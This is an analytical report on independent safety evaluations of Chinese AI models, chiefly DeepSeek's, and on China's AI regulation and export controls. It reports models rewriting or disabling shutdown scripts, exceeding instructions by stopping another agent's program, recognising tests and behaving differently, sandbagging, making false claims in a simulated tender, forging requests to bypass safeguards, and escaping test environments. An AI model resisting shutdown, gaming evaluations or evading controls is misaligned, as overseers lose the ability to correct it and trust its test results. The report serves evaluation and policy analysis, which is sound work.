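The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI reported a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. A widening gap would suggest that American limits on chip exports to China work, but the government could cite a narrow gap as a reason to tighten them, so it is hard to predict which way political pressure would push the figures.

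CAISI's method gives some protection against bias. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported that V4-Pro nearly matched the American models in mathematics and cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The main weakness is that two of the nine benchmarks are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole evaluation. However, developers cannot train their models on the answers to non-public tests. Such training may partly explain why V4-Pro looked only two months behind in DeepSeek's own tests.

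CAISI's figure of eight months and UK AISI's of four to seven could both be right. CAISI averaged five fields while UK AISI measured one, and GLM-5.2 came out after CAISI's test. National interest is more likely to affect which questions a government studies, and which number it puts in the headline, than individual scores. For example, CAISI has compared Chinese models' answers with Communist Party talking points, but none of its evaluations described here tests whether a model accepts being shut down.

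Chinese testers too may be under pressure to soften results that embarrass officials or the country's largest AI companies, because an organisation in Beijing needs good relations with both. Two Chinese evaluations from the autumn of 2026 nevertheless contain findings unfavourable to DeepSeek.

### Fangcun's test of V4.1-Flash

In October 2026, Fangcun AI tested V4.1 Flash-1017, an update of DeepSeek's current model. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent, including whether it exceeds a user's instructions, evades oversight or improperly influences people. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access. Fangcun used the public API between 4 and 25 October, but the update came out only on 17 October, so some of the earlier runs may have been on the older DeepSeek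 models that Fangcun used for comparison.

The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. This suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and did not treat the warning as an order to stop. Fangcun's researchers similarly concluded that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

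Reinforcement learning may explain this behaviour, since it can strengthen any strategy that keeps the work going. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told the Global Times that such strategies can count as progress in a controlled setting but, in real use, cross limits that people have set. He argued that training alone therefore cannot make models safe and that someone must also monitor them while they work.

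People who run their own copies of the model can also benefit from the drop to 2%. A filter on DeepSeek's servers would not cover those copies, but users can easily add an instruction to allow shutdown. They have to think of adding it, though, and the model does not always follow instructions. In a longer task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory although Fangcun had told it not to interfere with that program.

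V4.1-Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. In several areas it approached or matched leading closed models, according to the Global Times. But the published accounts don't include a figure for American models on the shutdown test or the number of runs behind the 39%. The 34 is a count of different evaluations, each of which may include many runs or only a few. Because Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service, the results may reflect the company's filters, in which case a downloaded copy could behave worse.

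### Concordia's test of V4-Pro

DeepSeek paid for the other evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026). It covered the August version of V4-Pro in five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia tested the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

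The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed and best open-weight models in all five areas. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and might make certain laboratory work easier for people without the necessary knowledge. Concordia considered cyberattacks and biology the main misuse concerns.

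The August version was substantially safer than the April one. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot, and it avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often, though still clearly less often than the other models. But its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia adapted its attacks to the model's defences. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, depending on the area. These results are probably an improvement on the nearly complete failure that FAR.AI found in the April version, but the two organisations used different attacks and measures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

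In the shutdown test, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is more relevant to anyone who downloads the weights, because DeepSeek's service-side filters are not included with them. A careful company can add its own filters, but many users won't, and an attacker has no reason to.

The lower figure also mattered much less in practice by the time Concordia published it, because DeepSeek had said it would move its own V4-Pro customers to V4.1-Flash in September. Most people still using V4-Pro in late November were therefore running it themselves or using another host, with whatever protections they or that host had added.

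Even the 40% figure may be too low for a copy that someone has altered. It describes the model as DeepSeek made it, without the extra guardrails. Concordia tested the model only through a programming interface and did not examine or retrain the weights. A test with the trained refusals removed would better show the worst case, though it would be more useful for studying cyber and biological misuse than shutdown resistance, since few people would deliberately train an agent to resist being shut down.

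Concordia's summary gives neither the number of cases nor a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how precise the two percentages are. If Concordia had counted 25 relevant cases in each setting, the model would have resisted in ten without guardrails and three with them. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 21% to 61% and 3% to 31%, and because they overlap, chance could explain much of the difference. With 250 cases in each setting, the intervals would be about 34% to 46% and 8% to 17%, and the guardrails would clearly have helped.

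Fangcun and Concordia tested different models in different ways, so the similarity of their results, 39% and 40%, is probably a coincidence. The lower figures are even less comparable, because Fangcun reached 2% by telling the model to accept shutdown, while Concordia reached 12% by adding guardrails. Concordia's summary gives no shutdown rates for GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, so it does not show whether DeepSeek's model is unusual.

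Under the policy DeepSeek published about a week later, Concordia's results would put V4-Pro at L1, the lightest level, in every area, because the model's capabilities were below those of the best open-weight model. But V4-Pro also resisted shutdown in 40% of cases. DeepSeek's policy includes tests of what a model is inclined to do, and this result shows why those tests should count as much as the level.

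### Reviews of Hy4 and GLM

Before releasing Hy4 in November 2026, Tencent had it reviewed by two outside organisations, Fangcun and the Israeli-American company Alice, as Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. In September, Concordia had worked with Z.ai on the risks of its open-weight GLM models, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Neither account describes what the testers found.

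Tencent has described its own results in general terms. According to Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. The outside reviewers could say whether they agree, ideally in the safety report that Tencent has promised to publish with the weights.

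One advantage of Tencent's timing over DeepSeek's was that Tencent could still have changed Hy4 before anyone used it if Alice or Fangcun had found a serious problem. Concordia published its results on DeepSeek's V4-Pro more than three months after the date in the model's version number, too late to prevent harm from copies people had already downloaded.

### What makes an evaluator independent

Concordia's contract with DeepSeek addressed the most obvious ways in which a customer can influence a test. The two sides agreed on the payment in advance, and it did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted them, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. The terms of the main evaluations differ as follows:

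| | Fangcun, V4.1-Flash | Concordia, V4-Pro | CAISI, V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Not DeepSeek | DeepSeek | US government |
| Access | Public interface | Interface, with and without guardrails | Weights on cloud servers that CAISI set up |
| Subject | Agents' behaviour | Dangerous skills, behaviour and safeguards | General and cyber skills |
| Possible bias | Sells safety products | May want more work from developers | Rivalry with China |

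A paid evaluator can be biased even when the contract is good. Concordia may hope that DeepSeek and other developers will hire it again, and a harsh report could discourage them. It also has ties to the companies in the test. It worked with Z.ai two months before using Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as a comparison model, and it helped write the framework on which DeepSeek appears to have based its red lines. These ties don't prove that Concordia softened its findings, and the 40% result and the large drop under attack suggest that it was willing to publish bad news.

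Concordia's public monitoring of frontier models is a partial safeguard against favoring paying customers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes this monitoring, which has covered 15 leading developers since 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. If Concordia treated a paying customer more gently, its results for that customer might start to differ from other testers' results, and someone could notice.

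DeepSeek still chose the evaluator, the model and the time. A developer could commission a test of an older model that it expects to do well, or hire another firm after a bad result. To prevent this, developers could agree to have every flagship model tested and pay into a common fund that an independent board would use to hire evaluators. They would also have to let the evaluators publish every report. No developer could then punish an evaluator by giving the next contract to someone else.

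Unpaid testers can also have interests of their own. Fangcun sells safety products, and it worked with the developer on Hy4. Unpaid testers may also get less access, since outsiders need the company's cooperation to test a model before its release, to see it without filters on the company's servers or to read its training records. DeepSeek's open weights reduce this problem for its published models, but not for those it is still deciding whether to publish.

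### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make test results unrepresentative, because a model may behave more carefully when it knows it is being tested than in ordinary use. Both Beijing organisations warned about it. Fangcun wrote that V4.1-Flash often appeared to know it was in a test, and Concordia found that models often showed this awareness in the shutdown test that produced the 40% figure.

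A 2025 study shows that models can be very good at recognising tests. Researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave nine leading models 1,000 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Typical clues were artificial web pages and the format of well-known benchmarks.

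In June 2026, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu a misalignment test from Anthropic, in which a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or continued operation. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% on awareness.

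In November, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a similar conclusion about leading Chinese and Western models, including ones from DeepSeek and Meta, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação*. The article gives no rates, so it does not help rank the models. The American developer Anthropic also acknowledges the problem, writing in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

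Recognising a test could push the shutdown results in either direction. A model might accept the shutdown because it expects the testers to approve, in which case the real rate of resistance would be above 40%. Or it might treat the scenario as a story and resist because nothing is at stake, in which case the real rate would be below 40%.

Test awareness is a bigger problem for claims that models have become safer. DeepSeek's models scored better on safety over 2026, but Chinese models also got better at recognising tests that year. Some of the progress that Fangcun and Concordia measured could come from models that behave better only when they recognise a test. The testers could compare runs in which a model's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. If the safety gains appear only in runs that mention a test, they probably don't carry over to ordinary use. This comparison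 would not be conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

More reassuringly, the 2025 study found that all nine models guessed they were in a test more often than they were. A model that mistakes ordinary work for a test may be as careful as it would be in a real one. But this mistake is not a reliable way to keep an agent safe, since better models may stop making it.

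In capability tests, a model could appear less dangerous by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Concordia checked its test records for refusals and unusual shortcuts that might distort the scores. It found few exact shortcuts but saw some tendency for models to search for the answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment.

### How much staged scenarios prove

Most tests of deception and shutdown use invented situations, which often make bad behaviour more likely. The 40% figure shows what V4-Pro may do when it has a task, access to its own shutdown script and a warning that someone is about to run the script. Most users never create all three conditions at once, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the model resists shutdown in ordinary use.

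Rates were even higher in a simulated business tender, in which agents competed for a fictional customer's contract. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview made false claims in 88% of sessions, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in 84% and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 in 88%, according to The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*, which summarises a Reuters review of more than 200 papers and technical documents. The agents became more deceptive after learning from earlier rounds. American models behaved similarly in the same experiment, so the results are better evidence of how agents act under competitive pressure than of anything specific to Chinese developers.

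Some of the behaviour has appeared outside staged scenarios. In September 2026, DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards to obtain answers, The AZB reported. In August, the American security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment built by UK AISI, as American companies' models had also done, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

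Records of real use would show how common the problem is. DeepSeek and other hosts could count how often an agent keeps working after a user tells it to stop, and an outside evaluator could check a sample of those cases without seeing customers' names. The count would miss copies of the model that people run privately, but real use would give a model fewer clues that it was being tested.

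## What the Chinese state requires of developers

DeepSeek chose to pay for Concordia's tests of severe risks. Before a chatbot opens to the Chinese public, it must pass tests that mostly concern what it says, such as whether it insults people or attacks the state. Official guidance covers severe risks in much more detail, but little of it is binding. In the autumn of 2026, several ministries announced plans that could change this, including one to ban exports of AI with strong hacking skills.

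### What a chatbot must pass before launch

China introduced its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in August 2023, according to UA.News' *人工智能威胁国家安全*. The measures apply to services for the public in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, is responsible for them with several ministries. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. In practice, this requirement covers any general chatbot.

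Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a new model and wants to open a chatbot to the public. It has to take roughly these steps:

1. Check the training data. At least 96% of the material must count as safe. Unsafe material includes calls to overthrow the state, violence, discrimination and the illegal use of people's images.
2. Test the finished model with prompts likely to produce forbidden answers. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
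3. Complete the security assessment and file the model with the regulator, which may ask the model questions of its own.
4. Have the security of its computer systems graded under a national protection scheme, and file the result.
5. Label what the model generates, with a notice that users can see and a hidden mark in the file's data.

The two percentages come from 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report on requirements that took effect in November 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write the requirements, so the largest developers have some influence on the rules they must follow. On the third step, Jackson cites a Financial Times report that CAC officials asked models about Xi Jinping and other sensitive subjects to check that the models "embody core socialist values".

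These tests are weak evidence about severe harm. A model can answer 25 of 500 forbidden prompts and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults, but a single good answer about making a nerve agent could be disastrous. Passing also depends more on refusing direct requests than on resisting attacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro could probably pass easily, since it refused every direct request in FAR.AI's tests, though it hardly ever withstood an attack.

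On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published the results of a year of inspections, and it took a similar view of where companies put their effort. It complained that most operators concentrate on making the model "say fewer wrong things" and have little verifiable control over how people use its output. That focus is a sensible response to the launch tests, which mostly check whether the model says wrong things. The bureau also found that more than 60% of the companies it inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, as Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* (2026). More than 200 services lacked the paperwork for step 4, and one leading developer had left the vetting and training of its outside data labellers entirely to a supplier.

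The bureau also warned that a filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a model is safe. But the dangers it lists are mainly rumours, fraud, data leaks and ordinary security holes. It does warn that criminals can use badly protected model interfaces for cyberattacks, which is the closest it comes to the severe risks in DeepSeek's policy.

Developers' duty to review the ethics of their research begins while a model is still in development. Under trial rules that took effect in December 2023, organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research must set up a review committee of at least seven people. DeepSeek's new ethics committee, which also has at least seven members, may partly serve to meet this requirement. Some projects need a second review by outside experts, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems for situations that endanger safety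 or health. The rules could in principle make a company examine severe risks before it trains a model, but much depends on how seriously its own committee takes them.

### Which duties reach published weights

The 2023 measures do not apply to uploading model weights to Hugging Face, because an upload does not provide a chatbot to the Chinese public. Actualno reports that Chinese regulation has mainly concerned public online services inside the country, and that companies treated the weights they posted on international platforms as research tools.

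| Duty | Public chatbot in China | Weights on a download site |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks, refusal tests and filing | The operator must complete them | None for the upload; anyone who builds a public service in China on the weights must register it |
| Labels on generated content | The operator must add them | Fall on whoever runs the model as a public service in China |
| Ethics review | For sensitive research | For sensitive research |

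A Shanghai start-up that builds a public tutoring app on Kimi counts as a service provider and must register and assess the app itself. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reports that police found many companies still believed the original developer's filing covered them. A foreign host such as Russia's MWS has no duty to register or assess in China.

The content rules still affect downloaded models indirectly. A developer that offers the same model as a chatbot in China has to train it to pass the refusal test, and that training changes the weights. Foreign users who download the model therefore get some of the political censorship, as well as whatever it has learned about refusing other requests, until someone trains these behaviors out.

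### What TC260 has written about severe risks

The most detailed official guidance comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works under the CAC and writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. None of the three versions is binding.

The framework's first version, in 2024, already described a future loss of control. According to NDTV's *Explained*, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, in 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website connected this principle to human survival.

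According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), Version 2.0 also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 worried mainly that a flaw in an open model can spread to every system built on it, and that criminals can train such a model for malicious purposes. It proposed only that developers do more to assess how flaws spread.

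To keep models from helping terrorists, TC260 recommended excluding sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. For loss of control, it suggested circuit breakers and a one-click way to take control in extreme situations. An emergency switch on the developer's servers could not protect downloaded copies of a model, though excluding the weapons data could.

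In September 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* stated more specifically that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy. An official Chinese body thus acknowledged the central safety problem of open weights. TC260 was not arguing for keeping models closed, since it also criticised closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards and users cannot adjust them.

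Version 3.0 treats loss of control as a less distant scenario. TC260 cites reports of models that changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Fangcun and Concordia measured the same behaviour in DeepSeek's models over the next two months. TC260 also mentions models that deliberately did badly when they noticed they were being tested, and others that broke out of a test environment into real systems. In the preface, it warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, possibly beyond what people can predict or control.

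A new appendix deals with agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis, compares it to a personnel system for AI. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve its riskiest actions. When retiring an agent, the operator withdraws its credentials and cleans up any processes it left running. These measures are useful because they do not depend on the model's good behaviour. For example, an agent without permission to edit its shutdown script cannot rewrite it unless it finds a way around the restriction.

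The framework also covers many risks that have little to do with severe harm. According to OhmyNews, these include threats to ideological security, damage to cultural diversity and the limits that carbon targets impose. TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a risk, because they can cut China off from chips and software. A company could spend years trying to follow the whole framework without testing whether its model helps people make pathogens.

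### How guidance becomes a duty

China can turn this kind of guidance into rules quickly. Sheehan and Singer found that four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Version 3.0 has five risk grades, and TC260 expects regulators in each industry to work out the details.

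Requirements on severe risk are developing more slowly. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The requirement to improve is hard to enforce because a company can meet it with almost any new safeguard.

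China is preparing a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which could be much stronger than existing requirements. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard required a shutdown test with a pass mark, results like Concordia's 40% would have legal consequences. The standard would be less useful if companies could pass by writing a document about human oversight.

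The number of standards China publishes is a poor guide to what it requires of AI developers. In September 2026 the government published 298 national standards at once, 47 of them on AI, voice interaction and smart services. Only 27 of the 298 are mandatory, and the mandatory ones described in Exame's *China aprova quase 300 normas para tecnologia, indústria e segurança* (2026) cover safety in mines and fire prevention in buildings. The AI standards are for uses like ports, energy and household services.

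### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, in Announcement 48, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) is the most detailed analysis of the proposal.

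Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the proposed ban covers AI with a high success rate in writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying itself. The last two are loss-of-control risks as well as hacking skills. Systems that find and exploit software flaws would need a licence. The two groups will be hard to separate, because a model that can exploit a flaw for a defender can also write malicious code. Kimi K3.1 Pro still exploited 81% of the flaws in Moonshot's own test after the company had cut the model's cyber training. Officials' choice of test could determine whether such a model needs a licence or cannot leave the country at all.

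A licence would also be necessary for the core technology of "world-leading" models, including their weights. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations, a common measure of computing power.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world on a recognised measure, which could be general performance, a special skill, usage, safety or training efficiency.

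The first condition uses the same threshold as a 2023 American executive order. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have reached about a fifth of that threshold, so the first condition would not cover any Chinese model released by 20 October. The second condition covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is much too small to be covered, although it did slightly better than Kimi on Moonshot's hacking test, so size is a poor measure of this danger. A developer could also design a model to stay just below the limit.

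The third condition is so broad that it could cover V4.1-Flash anyway, for example if the model is among the ten most heavily used. Like DeepSeek's own levels, the condition depends on what other companies release, so a rival's better model could move the tenth-ranked model out of the top ten and so exempt it from the controls.

The draft would affect open weights less than this list suggests. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that technology that is already public would be exempt and that open-source exports could receive automatic licences. Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would not be restricted, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). But running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though it could receive an automatic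 licence if the Chinese provider owns the servers.

Controlling weights more strictly than hosted access makes sense for safety. The exemption for public technology makes less sense, because it rewards a company for publishing a powerful model before the rules are final, an incentive ChinaTalk pointed out. The ministries could have been clearer about how the rules apply to models released during the consultation.

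The draft was still a proposal in mid-November, when the public consultation ended, according to Infobae. But since 16 October, one part of it has required companies to register exports of any of the 40 technologies before making them, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim duty in earlier revisions of the list.

The duty applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it to foreigners or puts it under foreign control. It is unclear whether uploading weights counts. An open licence does give foreigners permission to use a model, and the registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Registration does not stop a release, but the ministry would learn from it which models are going abroad and who is publishing them. Colville considers it an open question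 whether automatic licences will be extra paperwork or a new way to control open models. If officials can refuse or delay a licence for a model with dangerous capabilities, the state will have its first real check on publishing weights.

### Plans and warnings

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, said that the commission was speeding up legislation on AI. He promised safety standards and ethical guidelines covering models from development to use. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. A duty to disclose risks would be a large change for companies that have published safety results for few of their models.

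The statement only announces future rules, so developers have no new duty yet. Wang also promised transition periods, room for companies to experiment and correct mistakes, and continued support for open AI in the five-year plan that runs to 2030. Companies may not have to disclose anything for some time, and the state does not intend to end open releases.

Other officials had warned about loss of control since the summer. Wang Lihong of the CAC said on 1 September that particular vigilance was needed against frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. On 15 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. Neither statement placed any obligation on developers.

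The Ministry of State Security took a more political line. In August it published *AI开始“自己做决定”，国家安全部发出安全提醒* (2026), a notice about the OpenAI models that had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. The ministry criticized closed models as "black boxes", pointed out that the victims had needed a Chinese open model to investigate the attack, and advised citizens to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin. The danger it described was real, but the notice also helped promote Chinese developers. A month later the minister, Chen Yixin, named American models as a risk to China's infrastructure.

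The most useful of these warnings came from Hu Naying, an official at CAICT, a state think tank that helps write China's AI rules, in the Xinhua commentary *AI越界警示* (2026). She reported that CAICT had repeated some of the tests and found that certain frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems under particular conditions. She did not think this proved a general loss of control, but she acknowledged that China's methods for testing dangerous autonomous abilities and for monitoring models after release still needed work. She called for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release and new tests after major updates, which is close to what safety advocates want.

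### Severe risks or other priorities

Analysts disagree about what the state is trying to achieve. The more hopeful reading is that Beijing is building real controls on severe risks and that the framework shows what will become law. The framework's steadily increasing detail supports this reading. In two years TC260 went from speculating about self-aware machines to citing reported cases of models disabling their shutdown scripts and specifying limits on what agents may do. Sheehan and Singer thought the technical work might give "real weight" to previously mostly symbolic talk of safety. They also concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers, partly because the CAC released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. TC260 chose the same event for version 3.0, which makes it less likely that the warnings are only diplomacy.

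On a sceptical reading, the Chinese state puts content control, industrial growth and strategic advantage first. Sheehan and Singer themselves wrote in 2025 that control over political content had driven China's binding AI rules, and that the state gave development more weight than risk. Later evidence does not contradict them. In version 3.0, TC260 still calls innovation the "first priority", although it gives development and safety equal weight in the same sentence. The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports that the party and the cabinet issued guidelines in October 2026 that promised systems for monitoring AI risks and responding to emergencies, but also ordered the full rollout of AI across industry.

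The export draft is the most disputed case. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. But ChinaTalk describes the rules for frontier models and chip designs as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, and notes that China has used the same list for rare earths and battery materials, where its dominance gives it leverage over other countries. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told The National (*China targets AI technology exports with new controls*, 2026) that Beijing was going "full steam ahead" to control strategic exports despite the trade truce. Ding and Anderson quoted Charles Li of the security research group TeamT5, who thought Beijing increasingly regarded cyber skills as strategic assets.

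The draft's contents fit the sceptics' explanation better. The same list includes solar panels, gene therapies, chip designs and translation systems for China's minority languages, none of which has much to do with humans losing control of a model. An export rule also leaves a dangerous model available inside China. If the main aim were to prevent severe harm, one would expect a similar rule for domestic releases.

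Trade alone does not easily explain the ban on AI that can escape a test environment or copy itself. The state has a clear interest in keeping such systems from foreign attackers who might use them against China. A ban would also stop developers from publishing the systems' weights on international sites, which would protect people in other countries. It could therefore reduce severe harm even if officials adopted it mainly for strategic reasons.

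For now the sceptics describe the law more accurately, because a company can meet nearly all of its binding duties for a public chatbot without testing whether the model helps with a biological attack or resists being shut down. The hopeful reading rests on a prediction about rules that are still drafts. The case for it would be much stronger if the mandatory standard for agents included tests that a model can fail, or if officials refused a licence to publish weights because of the model's capabilities.

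## What developers did after outside criticism

Chinese regulators can order a developer to change its service, but other critics have to persuade the company or control something it wants. In 2025 and 2026 DeepSeek revised a paper for the journal Nature and changed its app for authorities in South Korea and Italy. It did much less in response to scorecards, and one of its engineers dismissed an American call to slow down.

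### Peer review at Nature

Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, eight months after the company released the model. Before accepting a paper, the journal sends it to independent experts, called referees, and the editors can reject it if the authors don't make the changes the referees ask for. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through this process, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, called it "a very welcome precedent". He argued that it becomes very hard to tell whether models pose risks if companies don't share details about them.

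In response to the referees, DeepSeek's researchers described the model in less human terms and explained more about its training data and safety. The final version, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), includes a statement on ethics and safety. The researchers concede there that attackers can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning skills make such plans more workable, and that anyone can weaken the protections of a public model by training it further.

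DeepSeek-AI's supplement to the paper includes a safety report of about eleven pages. The report covers the company's filters, standard safety benchmarks, an internal benchmark, results in different languages and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). DeepSeek rated R1's safety without the filters as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it much higher with them. DeepSeek also published the instructions it uses to review conversations for risk, so others hosting the model could rebuild part of the company's filters.

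The referees clearly influenced the text. Nature could have rejected the paper, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was its corresponding author, so the company's leadership presumably cared about the outcome. It is less clear how much of the safety report DeepSeek would have written anyway.

But the review came too late to make R1 safer, because people had been downloading it since January. DeepSeek had to describe the model better, which took little effort, but did not have to change it. None of the safety report's headings mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* also criticizes the limited safety evaluations, the unclear training data and the unresolved question of who is accountable for what the model writes.

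The improvement does not seem to have lasted. DeepSeek released V3.2 later that year without needing an editor's approval, and mentioned no safety tests.

### South Korea's privacy authority

DeepSeek's app became available in South Korea in January 2025. On 7 February the country's privacy authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission, announced an investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The app was sending users' prompts and information about their devices and networks to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, ByteDance's cloud subsidiary. DeepSeek said this was meant to improve the user experience, The Express Tribune reported.

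Nam Seok, who led the commission's investigation division, said that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had not told users or asked their permission, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek sent data to at least three companies in China and one in the United States, and its privacy policy mentioned none of these transfers when the service opened, according to CADE Project's *Privacy violations*.

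DeepSeek admitted it had not fully considered Korean law. New downloads of the app stopped in February, and on 10 April the company stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. Two weeks later the commission told it to have the transferred prompts destroyed and to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad.

Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek withdrew the app voluntarily or the commission suspended it. The difference probably matters little, because DeepSeek knew what the commission could do. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes two earlier cases. In July 2024 the commission fined AliExpress 1.97 billion won, roughly $1.4 million, for passing shoppers' details to foreign sellers without telling them. In a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, the commission ordered the deletion of a model, citing an illegal transfer of data to China.

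The commission seems proud of the result. The case came up in the final round of a competition for good administration in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. But an agency's account of its own success is not independent evidence. Outsiders can check fairly easily that an app has stopped sending data, but it is very hard for them to confirm that a company in Beijing has destroyed the data it received.

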